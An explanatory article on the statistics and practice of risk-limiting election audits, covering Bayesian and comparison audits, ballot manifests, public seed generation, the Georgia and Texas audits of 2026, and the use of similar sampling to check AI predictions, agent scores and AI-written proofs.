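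Rivest and Shen said that their method was not known to be risk-limiting. They tested a version that also used the machine's record of each ballot. In a 10,000-vote contest that the reported winner had lost by two votes, the neutral auditor with a 5 percent upset threshold accepted the wrong winner in 75 of 1,000 trials. Huang and colleagues later showed that a Bayesian polling audit does have a risk limit in a two-candidate contest, but that the limit is generally larger than the upset threshold. In their contests with 20,000 ballots, keeping the risk at 5 percent with the neutral prior required an upset threshold of 0.2 percent.

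In *Risk-Limiting Bayesian Polling Audits for Two Candidate Elections*, Vora (2019) explains the gap. The upset probability averages over all the ways the reported winner could have lost, including landslides that a small sample would expose. The risk limit has to hold for the hardest case, a tie or a loss by one vote. If the truth is close to that case, the real risk can be well above the upset probability, and nobody can tell from the sample whether it is.

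Vora also shows that BRAVO is a Bayesian audit with an unusual prior. The prior gives equal probability to the reported share being right and to the contest being tied. The gambler's wealth is then the odds in favour of the reported winner, so $20 means odds of 20 to 1 and an upset probability of 1/21, or 4.8 percent. The risk limit doesn't depend on this prior, so it still holds for someone who thinks a landslide for Boyd is possible.

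#### Choosing between the two

The strongest argument for the risk limit is that people who distrust each other don't have to agree on a prior. Rivest and Shen partly answer this by running several Bayesian audits on the same ballots. Each candidate gets an auditor who starts out believing that candidate won, and the audit stops only when all of these auditors and a neutral one are satisfied. In the contest decided by two votes, this reduced wrong acceptances from 75 to 42 in 1,000.

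Bayesian audits are more flexible because the computer only has to work out a winner from a set of ballots, so nobody has to find assertions that prove the outcome. Rivest (2018) says in *Bayesian Tabulation Audits Explained and Extended* that this made the method especially appealing for Australia's complicated Senate elections. Researchers built and tested a system for the 2016 election, but the electoral commission decided not to carry out the audit.

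Rivest also values being able to publish a meaningful result if the money runs out, such as an 80 percent chance that the reported winner really won. If that happens in a risk-limiting audit and the gambler's wealth peaked at $8, auditors can still report that the outcome would have passed at a risk limit of 1/8, or 12.5 percent. That figure doesn't depend on a prior, but it doesn't measure how likely it is that the reported winner really won.

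Officials can give a Bayesian audit a risk limit by setting the threshold low enough, as Huang and colleagues did. Their proof covers only contests with two candidates and no invalid votes, so it doesn't extend to elections like the Australian Senate's, where a Bayesian audit would be most useful.

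## Comparing the machine's record with the original, item by item

Some voting systems store the scanner's reading of every ballot, called a cast vote record, and can match each record to its paper ballot. A comparison audit uses these records, while a polling audit does not. Before the draw, the county commits to all 100,000 records, and anyone can add them up to confirm that they give Ames 52,000 votes and Boyd 48,000. Auditors then draw ballots at random, read each one by hand and compare it with its record. They only have to show that the records contain too little error to have changed the winner.

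If the machine recorded a vote for Ames but the paper ballot shows one for Boyd, correcting the record reduces Ames's lead by two votes. This error is called an overstatement because it made the reported lead larger than the true one. An understatement is the reverse, a vote recorded for Boyd that the paper shows was for Ames. Correcting it adds two votes to Ames's lead, so no number of understatements can mean that Boyd really won.

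### From errors to scores

Auditors can score the record as well as the ballot, using the same assorter as before (1 for Ames, 0 for Boyd, 1/2 otherwise). The overstatement, ω, is the record's score minus the ballot's score, so ω is 1 for a Boyd ballot recorded as Ames and 1/2 for a blank ballot recorded as Ames.

The records have an average score of 0.52. The average score on paper is 0.52 minus the average ω, so Ames won if and only if the average ω is below 0.02. For any contest, let v be the margin in the records, which is one less than twice their average score. The outcome is right when the average ω is less than v/2. In a two-candidate contest, v equals μ, which is 0.04 here.

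The gambler's test needs scores that are never negative and an average to compare with 1/2. Stark gets both by rescaling. Let u be the highest score the assorter can give, which is 1 in this contest. No ballot scores below 0, so ω cannot be larger than u, and 1 − ω/u cannot be negative. The average of 1 − ω/u is greater than 1 − v/(2u) exactly when the average ω is less than v/2. Dividing by twice that threshold, 2 − v/u, moves it to 1/2. The new score for each ballot is therefore

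B = (1 − ω/u)/(2 − v/u),

and Ames won if and only if the average of B is greater than 1/2. The scores in the county's contest are:

| Record | Ballot | ω | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ames | Boyd | 1 | 0 |
| Ames | Blank | 1/2 | 0.255 |
| Same as the ballot | Any | 0 | 0.510 |
| Boyd | Blank | −1/2 | 0.765 |
| Boyd | Ames | −1 | 1.020 |

### Why the sample is so much smaller

A ballot that matches its record scores 0.510, so the gambler makes a small profit on it whether the vote was for Ames or for Boyd. If the records are accurate, the gambler in a comparison audit never loses and can bet everything each time. Each ballot then multiplies the wealth by 1/(1 − μ/2), which raises its logarithm by about μ/2. In a polling audit, the gambler loses money on every Boyd ballot and has to bet cautiously, so the logarithm rises by only about μ²/2 per ballot.

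Reaching 1/α takes about 2 ln(1/α)/μ ballots, compared with 2 ln(1/α)/μ² in a polling audit. For Ames's 4-point lead and a 5 percent risk limit, the audit takes 149 ballots instead of 3,768.

Betting everything is dangerous, because a single Boyd ballot recorded as Ames would leave the gambler with nothing and force a full count. *Introduction to Risk-Limiting Election Audits*, a set of course notes from the University of California, Berkeley, points out that this could happen simply because the auditors pulled out the wrong ballot. The Kaplan-Markov rule deals with the problem by treating the largest possible error as slightly larger than it really is. It multiplies that bound by a number γ, which the notes set at 1.03905. For a two-candidate contest, the audit can stop after n ballots when

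(1 − μ/(2γ))ⁿ ÷ (the product of 1 − ω/γ over all n ballots) ≤ α.

The left side is 1 divided by the gambler's wealth. In Ames's contest, this γ amounts to betting 96 percent of the wealth each time. Mohanty and colleagues reported in 2019 that most Colorado counties used a simplified version of the rule in the audits that state law required. At a 5 percent risk limit, it gives these sample sizes:

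| Margin | No discrepancies | One Boyd ballot recorded as Ames | One Ames ballot recorded as Boyd |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 61 | 128 | 48 |
| 4 points | 155 | 323 | 120 |
| 1 point | 622 | 1,302 | 482 |

When the margin is ten times smaller, a comparison audit needs about ten times as many ballots, while a polling audit would need a hundred times as many. One reversed vote in Ames's favour adds 67 ballots at a 10-point margin and 680 at a 1-point margin. A blank ballot recorded as Ames adds about a fifth as many. A reversed vote against Ames reduces the sample by less than the opposite error increases it, because it only doubles the gambler's wealth, while the opposite error takes away 96 percent of it. One error of each kind would cancel out in the tally, but the audit would still need more ballots than if it had found neither.

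Betting nearly everything works well only when the records are nearly perfect. Suppose the scanners recorded 600 of the county's Boyd ballots as Ames, an error rate of 0.6 percent. Ames would still have won by 2,800 votes, but the wealth of a gambler who bet nearly everything would tend to shrink, and the audit would probably end in a full count. A gambler who bet half the wealth each time would reach $20 after about 500 ballots. Someone auditing the output of an AI system that makes occasional mistakes would also need to bet cautiously, or adjust the bets after seeing how common mistakes were in the sample so far.

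### Drawing the items that could do the most damage

Any one ballot can distort Ames's lead by at most two votes, so it makes sense to give every ballot the same chance of being drawn. Other audits sample items of very different sizes. When Hall and colleagues audited Measure B in Marin County in 2008, they compared hand and machine counts for whole batches of ballots, and gave each batch a chance of selection proportional to the largest error it could contain.

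One polling-place batch had 316 ballots, with 151 reported votes for the measure and 110 against. If all 316 voters had really voted against it, the reported lead of 41 votes should have been a deficit of 316, so the batch could have overstated the margin by at most 357 votes. The county's software could not report mail votes batch by batch, so the auditors had to assume that every mail ballot might have been a "no" counted as a "yes", an error of two votes per ballot. A mail batch of only 258 ballots could therefore have overstated the margin by up to 516 votes, which made it about 45 percent more likely to be drawn than the larger polling-place batch. Better records would have reduced the number of ballots to count.

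Auditors who draw this way divide the error they find in a batch by the batch's bound, which is the largest error it could have held. This ratio is called the batch's taint. A batch with ten times the bound comes up ten times as often, but each unit of error in it adds only a tenth as much to its taint. The two effects cancel, so the average taint over many draws, multiplied by the sum of all the bounds, gives the total error. Auditors can then test, as before, whether that total is large enough to change the outcome.

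Auditors can partly solve the problem of a single ballot that carries 5,000 votes if they know in advance which ballot could carry that many. They can make that ballot 5,000 times as likely to be drawn as any other, which gives it a 4.8 percent chance of coming up on each draw and a 95 percent chance of appearing at least once in 62 draws. Weighting the draw doesn't help if any ballot might carry 5,000 votes.

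### Letting AI predictions steer the draw

Accountants already sample in proportion to the reported value of each account, because that value limits how much the account can be overstated. A sale recorded at $10,000, for example, cannot be overstated by more than $10,000. Shekhar, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement*, add an AI system that reads receipts and databases and predicts how badly each transaction is misstated. The system's accuracy on a new company's books is unknown, so the method is meant to save work when the predictions are good and keep its guarantee when they are bad.

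The method estimates what share of the total recorded value is misstated. For each possible share, a hypothetical gambler bets that it is not the true one, and the audit rules that share out when the gambler's wealth reaches 1/δ. The remaining shares form an interval that contains the true share with probability at least 1 − δ. The audit stops when the interval is narrow enough.

Suppose a company has two invoices. One is for $9,000 and 10 percent misstated, and the other is for $1,000 and 50 percent misstated. The total misstatement is $900 + $500, or 14 percent of the $10,000. An auditor who draws one invoice at random can estimate this by dividing its misstatement, as a share of the $10,000, by the chance of drawing it:

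| Chance of drawing the $9,000 invoice | Estimate if drawn | Estimate if the other is drawn | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 18% | 10% | 14% |
| 90% | 10% | 50% | 14% |
| 64.3% | 14% | 14% | 14% |

The estimate is right on average whatever the chances of picking each invoice, so an AI system can set those chances without biasing the audit. Good predictions of the misstatements make the estimates vary less. In the last row, the chances are proportional to the true misstatements, so either invoice gives exactly the right answer.

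Bad predictions can still waste a lot of effort. If the AI system rated the $9,000 invoice as almost certainly correct and gave it a 1 percent chance of being drawn, drawing it would produce an estimate of 900 percent. A gambler trying to show that the misstatement is small would have to make tiny bets to avoid being ruined by such a draw. If the system set the chance to zero, the auditors could never find the error. Shekhar and colleagues therefore let predictions set the chances only when the predictions' accuracy is known to lie within a certain range.

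When the accuracy of the AI system's predictions is unknown, the auditors draw transactions in proportion to recorded value and use the predictions afterwards. If they draw a transaction that the system rated as more suspicious than average, they adjust the estimate downwards before the gambler bets on it. These adjustments average to zero, so the guarantee holds for any predictions, even random ones. The auditors use earlier draws to set the size of the adjustments, which shrink if the predictions are unrelated to the errors.

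The main experiments used simulated transactions. Sampling transactions in proportion to their value required far fewer checks than sampling them all with equal probability, particularly when a few were much larger than the rest. To test the adjustments, the researchers simulated 200 transactions, 40 of them large, and made predictions by mixing the true misstatements with random noise. When the mix was 90 percent truth, the predictions greatly reduced the number of checks, and the reduction shrank as the noise increased. Errors in real predictions may be harder to handle than random noise, so the simulations are better evidence that the method works as designed than of how much it would save an accounting firm.

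This audit also focuses less on the outcome than an election audit does. It measures total misstatement, so errors in opposite directions add up instead of cancelling. An auditor could turn the estimate into a test of a conclusion by fixing the largest tolerable share of misstatement in advance and approving the accounts once the whole interval was below it.

#### Later uses on AI output

*Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (Lin, Krever and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar method, called ATLAS, to real data. Companies pay landowners for biodiversity, based on scores calculated from labelled wildlife records. In data from Kenya, the submitted labels gave a diversity score of 8.16, while the labels corrected by experts gave 4.94. A few cattle mislabelled as lions can inflate the score much more than many confusions between two common species. ATLAS predicts how experts would correct each group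 of records and samples more often from large groups where the effect on the score is most uncertain. Every group still has some chance of being sampled, and the guarantee holds even if the predictions are wrong.

ATLAS needed a median of 603 expert checks to estimate the share of wrong labels among 33,403 Kenyan records to within two percentage points. An earlier method that draws records at random needed a median of 4,021. Lin and colleagues also compared ATLAS with Shekhar's methods on four datasets. On three, ATLAS had the lowest median of any method that allows stopping at any time. On the fourth, one of Shekhar's methods had a lower median but reached the required precision within the budget in only three-quarters of the runs.

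*GateAudit* (Panda, 2026) uses a comparison audit to pick the best of several AI agents. Running every agent on every task to the end is expensive, so one version first runs them with a limit on the number of steps. An agent that finishes a task within the limit keeps its score, and an unfinished run counts as a failure. These provisional scores are the record that the audit checks against complete runs. Finishing a run can turn a failure into a success but never the reverse, so completing the provisional leader's runs cannot lower its score, and the audit only has to complete its rivals' unfinished runs. When scores were close, audits that allowed for errors in both directions used 84 to 99 percent of the full runs. Panda's method saved 54 to 87 percent of the expensive work in its main tests, but as little as 6.6 percent with stricter step limits.

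The audit's weakness is that it never rechecks the scores it treats as final. Ruling out some errors in advance saves effort only if those errors are impossible. In tests where 2 percent of those scores were wrong, the audit picked the wrong winner 31.5 percent of the time. A separate random check of 150 of those scores detected the problem in 94 percent of runs and reduced the wrong picks to zero.

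### Counting every disagreement alike

These audits all take into account how each error would affect the result. *Doing More With Less* (Ek, Blom and colleagues, 2026) studies a simpler audit that counts only how many records disagree with their ballots. It confirms the outcome if there are fewer disagreements than the number of wrong records needed to change the winner. For Ames, that number is 2,000, or 2 percent of the ballots.

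When the records are accurate, this simplification adds almost no work. In simulations with 100,000 ballots and the same 2 percent threshold, the audit checked an average of 153 ballots when the records were accurate, 295 when 0.3 percent of ballots had disagreements, and 1,583 when 1 percent did. Once disagreements are about as common as the threshold, the audit usually ends in a full count. This happens even if every error recorded a vote for Ames as one for Boyd. An ordinary comparison audit would finish early in that case, because finding those errors makes Ames's win more certain.

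With this method, nobody has to find assertions or trace the effect of each kind of error. Some Scottish councils elect several members at once by the single transferable vote, a ranked system. Its rules for transferring votes are so complicated that no efficient audit existed for contests with more than two seats. In Glasgow's Greater Pollok ward, 11 candidates competed for four seats and 8,869 people voted. Ek and colleagues knew that at least 161 records would have to be wrong for the result to change. When the records were accurate, a simulated audit had to check 168 ballots.

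That minimum can be hard to find. In one of the paper's examples, with 60 ranked ballots, the winner leads the final round by four votes, but a single wrong record could change the winner by changing who is eliminated first. An audit that uses too low a number is still valid but needs a larger sample. An AI-written study whose conclusion comes from a long calculation could suit this kind of audit, if someone can prove how many of its labels would have to be wrong to reverse the conclusion.

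### Something to check, and something to check against

Hall and colleagues say that auditors need both "something to check" and "something to check against". In a comparison audit, the "something to check" is the machine's record of each item, and the machine's owner has to commit to these records before the draw. Otherwise, someone could correct only the sampled records and leave the errors in the rest. The records must also add up to the reported outcome, or the audit would confirm a different result from the one announced.

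The second requirement is a source of truth that doesn't depend on the record. Paper ballots provide this because voters mark them before the scanner reads them. The drug study can meet both requirements if the AI system publishes its label for every patient before the draw, and doctors then read the patients' original files. If it publishes only a recovery rate, the doctors have no labels to compare and would have to run a polling audit. A pension program can commit to a payment for each person, but the auditors also need their own way to work out what the law prescribes. A proof records every step, but there is no original to compare the steps with, so the checker has to judge whether each one is valid.

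## The conditions behind the guarantee: record, random draw and full count

The gambler's $20 is evidence that Ames won only if the ballots show what the voters chose and each ballot had its proper chance of being drawn. Sampling can't establish either condition, so officials have to establish both separately. The risk limit doesn't include the chance that they got this wrong, so a 5 percent limit holds only if the paper, the inventory and the draw are all sound.

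### Paper that shows what voters chose

Stark calls a paper record trustworthy if a full hand count of it would show the true winners. Suppose someone replaces 2,001 Boyd ballots with forged Ames ballots on election night, before anyone scans them. The scanners then count the paper correctly, every record matches its ballot, and the audit confirms the wrong winner.

A compliance audit looks for this kind of problem by examining how officials kept and tracked the ballots from the time voters cast them until the end of the audit, using evidence such as seals and custody logs. Stark lists some of the accounting in an interview, Rosenfeld's *Georgia's Hand Count of 2020 ballots was No Risk-Limiting Audit* (2020). The number of blank ballots sent to a precinct should equal the number that came back voted, spoiled or unused, and the number of signatures in the poll book should match the number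 of ballots cast. The audit ends in a judgement about whether the paper is in good enough order. If it isn't, a larger sample won't help. This judgement isn't a probability, so it can't be added to the risk limit.

A paper ballot can also be wrong from the start. Many voters make their choices on a touchscreen, and a ballot-marking device prints the ballot. If the device prints the wrong name, only the voter can catch it. Stark cites experiments in which voters rarely checked these printouts or noticed errors, despite signs and spoken and written instructions to check them.

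Suppose the devices in Ames's county switched 2,200 Boyd votes to Ames, and one affected voter in 20 noticed and asked for a fresh ballot. Officials would hear 110 complaints from 100,000 voters, and they couldn't tell whether a device was faulty or a voter had touched the wrong name. The other 2,090 switched votes would be enough for Ames to win, and a hand count of every ballot would also show Ames winning. Stark concludes that auditing such printouts can't limit the risk of a wrong winner, unless the "right" winner means whoever the paper shows.

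Georgia's election officials take nearly the opposite view. The Georgia Secretary of State's *New Georgia Audit Reveals Every Ballot Error Came from Hand-Marked Ballots* (2026) describes an audit of 1,111,856 ballot images from the June 2026 runoffs and argues that hand-marking is the greater danger to voter intent. Some of this is surely right, since people do make faint and stray marks. But an image shows only what is on the paper. If a device printed the wrong name, the ballot would still be legible and an audit of images would treat it as correct, so the finding doesn't answer Stark's objection.

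Georgia's scanners have also counted votes from a printed QR code, which voters can't read. A 2024 state law barred these codes from the official count after July 1, 2026, according to News From The States' *Georgia officials kicked off an audit of this month's election* (2026). Auditors who read the printed names can catch a mismatch with the code, but not a ballot on which both are wrong.

An AI system's log of its own experiments has the same weakness as a printed ballot that nobody checked. Comparing a research report with the log only shows whether the two agree, which is little use if the log is wrong.

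### A complete inventory

Auditors use a ballot manifest, which lists every batch of ballots and how many it holds, to draw the sample. A ballot missing from the manifest cannot be drawn.

Suppose the county copies its manifest from the scanners, which recorded 100,000 ballots, while a box of 5,000 Boyd ballots sits unscanned in a storeroom. Boyd really won by 53,000 to 52,000, but the 100,000 listed ballots all match their records, so a comparison audit confirms Ames every time. The chance of confirming the wrong winner is therefore 100 percent, even though the audit's risk limit is 5 percent.

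Wrong box sizes in a manifest can do similar damage even when the total is right. Suppose a contest is tied, with 50,000 ballots for Ames in half the boxes and 50,000 for Boyd in the other half. The manifest wrongly lists 52,000 ballots in the first group and 48,000 in the second. Auditors running a polling audit pick a box with probability proportional to its listed size and then draw a random ballot from it, so 52 percent of their draws are for Ames. The tie looks like a 4-point win for Ames, and the audit will probably confirm it. Each group's listed size is off by only 4 percent, the same as the apparent margin. Fuller and colleagues state the general rule that errors in batch sizes about as large as the margin are enough to void the guarantee.

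#### Counting missing ballots as the worst case

Auditors can cope with some missing ballots if they know the largest number of ballots that could exist. Without such a limit, as Stark points out, any candidate could be the true winner. The limit has to come from a source other than the scanners, such as the number of voters who signed in.

Suppose the poll books show 100,500 voters but the county has records for only 100,000 ballots. In a comparison audit, the auditors add 500 "phantom" records and score each one 1/2, as if it were blank. If they draw a phantom, they score the missing ballot 0, as if it were a vote for Boyd. This takes 500 votes off Ames's lead of 4,000, and the audit can still confirm Ames if the rest of the records are good. With 4,000 ballots missing, the phantoms would cancel the whole lead, and the audit would almost certainly end in a full count.

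Each phantom drawn adds work to the audit. A gambler who bets everything loses about half the money on one and needs about 34 matching ballots to win it back. Auditors also assume the worst about any ballot they can't find. Stark proves that the risk limit still holds when they treat every ballot they can't account for this way. Colorado withholds some records that might reveal how a particular person voted. If those votes are still in the tally, an auditor who draws one has to assume that its record had the highest possible score for the winner.

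The drug study needs an inventory too. If the AI system supplies the list of patients, the doctors cannot draw a patient whom the system left out, so the hospitals would have to supply their own count.

#### What an inventory costs

The usual way to build a manifest without trusting the scanners is to count the ballots in every batch by hand. Counting is quicker than reading votes, but somebody still has to handle every ballot, which sampling was supposed to avoid. Fuller and colleagues modelled audit time and found that this inventory work accounts for 95 to 99 percent of it in large states at moderate margins. Researchers working on smaller samples have mostly been trying to shorten the remaining 1 to 5 percent.

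Their alternative starts with a rough estimate of each batch's size, based on its weight or the height of the stack, which might be accurate to within 10 percent. The auditors check the scanner's figures against these estimates to rule out large errors. They then draw batches at random, in proportion to the scanner's figures, and count the ballots in those batches exactly. If every count agrees, the auditors can trust the scanner's figures for most of the ballots. The risk limit includes the chance that this test passes wrongly.

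The rough measurement makes the random check much more useful. Suppose weighing has shown that no batch is off by more than 10 percent. If 90 randomly drawn batches contain no mistakes, we can be 99 percent confident that at most 5 percent of the ballots are in wrongly listed batches, however many batches the state has. The total error would then be at most about 0.5 percent.

For California, with 16 million ballots and a margin of 3 points, the modeled time for a comparison audit falls by a factor of about 438. Such an audit needs only about 200 ballots at a 5 percent risk limit, so the inventory took almost all the time. The saving implies a share of over 99.7 percent, slightly more than the paper's general range. The time for a polling audit falls by a factor of about 27, because auditors still have thousands of ballots to read. These figures come from a model, not a timed audit, so the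 ratios could change a good deal with different assumptions about how fast people count.

#### Duplicate identifiers

Fuller and colleagues also address the difficulty of finding a particular paper ballot in a comparison audit. When voters feed their own ballots into a scanner, the ballots drop into a bin in random order, which protects privacy. Some scanners print an identifier on each ballot, but auditors still have to search through half the batch on average to find the one they want. Fuller and colleagues propose drawing a paper ballot first and using its identifier to look up the matching record, a method they call direct ballot selection.

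It creates a new way to cheat. Suppose that Boyd really won by 50,001 votes to 49,999, and that a corrupted scanner printed the same identifier on two Boyd ballots. Both ballots match a single Boyd record, which leaves a spare record that the scanner can fill with a vote for Ames under an identifier that isn't on any ballot. If the scanner does this 2,001 times, the records show Ames winning by 52,000 to 48,000, yet every ballot the auditors draw agrees with its record. In an ordinary comparison audit, the auditors start from the records, so they would come across the invented ones and find no ballots for them.

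Auditors using direct selection therefore also check the sample for repeated identifiers. This takes a much larger sample, because they find a repeat only if they draw both ballots of a pair. In this example, 149 ballots would almost never include a pair. A 95 percent chance of finding at least one would take about 3,900 ballots, which is about as many as a polling audit of a 4-point contest needs. At a 1-point margin, direct selection would need about 7,700 ballots, compared with about 60,000 for a polling audit. Fuller and colleagues report the same pattern for contests the size of a congressional district. At margins of 0.5 to 1 point, direct selection needed at least 77 percent fewer ballots than the polling methods they compared it with.

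### A draw that nobody can predict

A computer program chooses which ballots to pull, starting from a number called the seed. The same seed always produces the same list, so observers can run the program themselves and check that officials pulled the right ballots. But anyone who knows the seed in advance can also work out which ballots will be pulled.

Committing to the records first stops anyone from correcting only the sampled ones, but it doesn't help if a dishonest official then picks the seed in private. Suppose 2,001 of the records wrongly list Boyd ballots as votes for Ames. A sample of 149 ballots misses all of them about 5 percent of the time, so the official could keep trying seeds until one produced such a sample, which would take about 20 attempts on average.

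Officials therefore have to finalize the records and the manifest before they generate the seed in public. In Georgia, randomly picked state employees rolled 20 ten-sided dice in November 2026, according to WSB-TV's *Georgia election 2026* (2026). Texas scheduled a livestream of its draw for November 18, and *Texas launches audit of Senate race results after Democratic sweep* (Radcliffe, 2026) reports that the state also used 20 ten-sided dice.

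Officials can commit to a file before releasing it by publishing its hash, a short code computed from the file with a standard formula. Even a tiny change to the file gives a different hash, and finding a second file with the same hash is practically impossible. The Georgia Secretary of State's *Georgia's 2024 Statewide Risk Limiting Audit Confirms Voting System Accuracy* describes how the state did this. An official posted the hash of the machine tallies on social media on November 15, 2024, and the state later released the tallies. Anyone could then recompute the hash and confirm that these were the tallies the audit had started with. Withholding the tallies also keeps people who count a batch by hand from knowing which total they are expected to reach.

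### A full count that replaces the result

The risk limit depends on officials actually counting every ballot when the evidence stays weak, and on that count replacing the reported result.

Suppose Boyd really won but was reported as the loser, and the audit would call for a full count 95 percent of the time. If officials may decide whether to hold the full count and do so only half the time, the wrong result survives 5 percent plus half of 95 percent of the time, or 52.5 percent. If the law doesn't let the full count change the result, the wrong winner always takes office. The audit may still be useful as a warning in these cases, but it doesn't limit the risk.

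American laws vary on whether an inconclusive audit must lead to a full count. MIT Election Lab says that such an audit *may* lead to a partial or full recount, and Radcliffe writes that in Texas a full hand recount "may ultimately be ordered if necessary". A partial recount doesn't restore the guarantee unless it is part of a procedure that continues to a full count if the evidence remains weak.

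Officials must also be able to finish the full count before the deadline for certifying the result. Georgia showed in 2020 that even a large state can do this. Teams in all 159 counties counted just over 5 million presidential ballots by hand between November 11 and November 19, according to the *Risk-Limiting Audit Report* (2020) from VotingWorks, the nonprofit that supplied the audit software.

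### Colorado's county-by-county start

Colorado's law required risk-limiting audits from 2017, though some counties could be exempted. *Next Steps for the Colorado Risk-Limiting Audit (CORLA) Program* (Lindeman, McBurnett and colleagues, 2018) describes the first round, in November 2017. Counties whose machines could match each record to its ballot ran comparison audits, and others ran polling audits. The state was replacing its older equipment, and Lindeman and colleagues expected 98.2 percent of active voters to be in counties that could match records to ballots by June 2018.

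The first audits covered only contests held within a single county, because the software treated every contest as a single-county contest. The margin and the risk limit apply to the whole contest, so separate county audits can miss errors that change the overall result. Suppose a candidate's reported lead is 1 point statewide and 30 points in a county with a fifth of the state's ballots. An audit based on the county's margin could accept reversed votes on nearly 15 percent of the county's ballots. That is almost 3 percent of the state's ballots, enough to turn the 1-point lead into a loss of nearly 5 points.

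Contests that crossed county lines raised another difficulty, because some counties had matching records and others didn't. One crude solution was to count every ballot in the counties with older machines. Another was to treat every ballot drawn there as a Boyd ballot recorded as Ames, which keeps the risk limit but can force far more checking elsewhere. The paper recommends splitting the winner's lead into two error allowances, one for each group of counties. If Ames leads by 4,000 votes, for example, the auditors might test whether errors inflated the lead by less than 3,000 votes in one group and less than 1,000 in the other. If both are true, Ames won. The auditors can use the method that suits each group's machines and apply the contest's full risk limit to each group, as long as a full count in one automatically triggers a full count in the other.

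### The dispute over Georgia's 2020 count

Joe Biden's lead over Donald Trump in Georgia was about 0.3 percent. State officials and VotingWorks described the hand count that followed as a risk-limiting audit. VotingWorks reasoned that, with such a small margin, a full count was the efficient way to finish the audit. The hand count changed the margin by 496 votes, according to VotingWorks, and put Biden ahead by 12,284.

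Stark, who invented risk-limiting audits, told Rosenfeld that this count was not one. One objection was that the counties had taken their inventory from the voting system. During the count, they discovered batches nobody had scanned and memory cards nobody had uploaded. Stark argued that officials should have found these before the audit began, since a random sample drawn from the machines' list could not have included the missing ballots. This flaw would have been serious in a sampling audit but matters less in a full count, where people handle the paper itself, and the counties did find several thousand uncounted votes this way. But officials still needed an independent inventory to show that no ballots were missing.

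The legal objection is harder to answer. Stark said that Georgia's law did not allow the audit to change the outcome, so by definition it could not limit the risk of certifying the wrong winner. But VotingWorks described the audit as legally binding. Both could be right if the law required the state to hold an audit but not to act on the results. If Stark is right about the law, the count was not a risk-limiting audit, however carefully people counted.

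Stark also complained that observers could not check whether the numbers entered into the software matched the hand counts. Rosenfeld reported a related concern from Harvey Branscomb, an election activist in Colorado, that local officials could compare their hand totals with the machine totals before submitting them and look for mistakes only where the two disagreed. Recounting until the numbers match would make the machines look more accurate than they were. The count is still strong evidence that Biden won, because hidden errors would have changed the winner only if they favoured him by more than 12,000 votes on balance.

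Stark disputed that the small margin required a full count. At a 10 percent risk limit, a polling audit would have been expected to need over a million ballots, but a comparison audit would have needed about 2,000. (BRAVO's formula gives about 770,000 for the polling audit.) About a quarter of Georgia's ballots were already suitable for a comparison audit. Stark suggested rescanning the rest to produce records that auditors could match to the paper.

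### Georgia and Texas in November 2026

By 2022 Georgia had moved to batch comparison, in which auditors hand-count randomly chosen batches of ballots and compare each total with the machine's. Its audit of the November 2026 election was the largest sampling audit the state had run. Focal News' *Georgia's Largest-Ever Risk-Limiting Audit Confirms 2026 Midterm Results With 99.98% Match* (2026) says the audit covered 20 contests, including all 14 congressional races, at a 5 percent risk limit. Auditors examined 600 batches containing 1,050,204 ballots.

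The sample was so large partly because the auditors had to count whole batches, which averaged 1,750 ballots. Fuller and colleagues estimate that in Connecticut, a batch comparison audit of a contest with a 1-point margin would mean reading over 500,000 ballots at a 5 percent risk limit. An audit that matched single ballots to their records would need about 1,200.

Georgia's audit limits the chance of missing a wrong winner in each contest to 5 percent, and only if the conditions about paper, inventory and a binding full count hold. The Secretary of State, Brad Raffensperger, therefore claimed too much when he said that it gave voters "hard, mathematical proof that their vote is secure". The widely advertised 99.98 percent match rate measures the tally's accuracy. It means that about 300 of 1,539,171 checks disagreed, each check being one ballot examined for one contest. The same rate would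 be reassuring in a contest with a 10-point margin but much less so in one decided by a handful of votes.

Texas began its first statewide risk-limiting audit the same month, after several years of pilots. The state chose the US Senate race, which James Talarico had won by about 1.19 million votes, or 12 points. Counties compared randomly selected paper ballots with the reported results. At a 5 percent risk limit, confirming a lead that large would take about 420 ballots on average in a polling audit, or about 50 in a comparison audit that found no discrepancies. But confirming the Senate result does not guarantee the results of closer contests on the same ballots.

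Some conservative critics told their followers that the Texas audit was worthless. Radcliffe quotes the former CBS correspondent Lara Logan, who wanted a check of all the paper instead of "a fraction of the votes", and the podcaster Joe Oltmann, who wrote, "A dice roll is not an audit." The objection to sampling is weak in a 12-point race, where a few hundred randomly drawn ballots would be very unlikely to indicate the wrong winner. Oltmann's demand that officials publish every chain-of-custody record is more reasonable, because a compliance audit depends on those records. Logan also wanted officials to verify voters' eligibility, which even a full hand count can't do.

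## AI-written proofs

Ames would still win the county even if the scanners had misread 1,999 Boyd ballots as votes for Ames. But a single false step usually invalidates a proof, because later steps depend on it.

If an AI system writes a proof with 200 steps, exactly one of them false, and a checker reads 20 steps drawn at random, the checker has a 90 percent chance of missing the false step. To reduce that chance to 5 percent, the checker would have to read 190 steps.

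In general, if f of the n steps are false and the checker reads b of them, the chance of missing every false step is

C(n − f, b) / C(n, b),

where C(n, b) is the number of ways to choose b steps from n. With one false step, this simplifies to 1 − b/n. For a proof with 200 steps and a 5 percent risk limit, the formula gives these workloads:

| False steps among the 200 | Steps the checker must read |
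|---|---|
| 1 | 190 |
| 2 | 155 |
| 10 | 51 |
| 50 | 11 |

Sampling is a quick way to reject careless work. But the checker doesn't know how many steps are false, so the risk limit α has to hold in the hardest case, a single false step. To meet it, the checker has to read (1 − α)n of the proof's n steps.

Choosing the steps more cleverly can't reduce this number. The false step could be anywhere, so the checker must have at least a 95 percent chance of reading each step, which means reading at least 190 steps on average. The checker would also read 190 steps on average by rolling a twenty-sided die and reading the whole proof unless it lands on 1. Sampling steps is therefore no more efficient than rolling the die, although in an election, sampling ballots is far more efficient than rolling a die to decide whether to count them all.

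In *More Claims, Less Evidence*, Bańka and Chudziak (2026) apply the same formula to long AI-written texts, such as summaries a digital library might publish. They assembled texts from labeled claims and simulated a reviewer who checks five claims at random and passes the text if all five are supported. When a text had two unsupported claims, the reviewer missed both 22 percent of the time in 10-claim texts and 88 percent of the time in 80-claim texts. The simulated reviewer never misjudged a claim, so the experiment mostly confirms the arithmetic.

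A pass is also weaker evidence that a text has no unsupported claims when the text is longer. If half of all texts have none, a text of 10 claims that passes has an 82 percent chance of having none, compared with 53 percent for a text of 80. Keeping that chance at 80 percent or more takes 5 checks for the short text and 40 for the long one. The chance declines much less if the number of errors grows with the length of the text. If a fifth of the claims in every flawed text are unsupported, it falls only from 82 to 76 percent.

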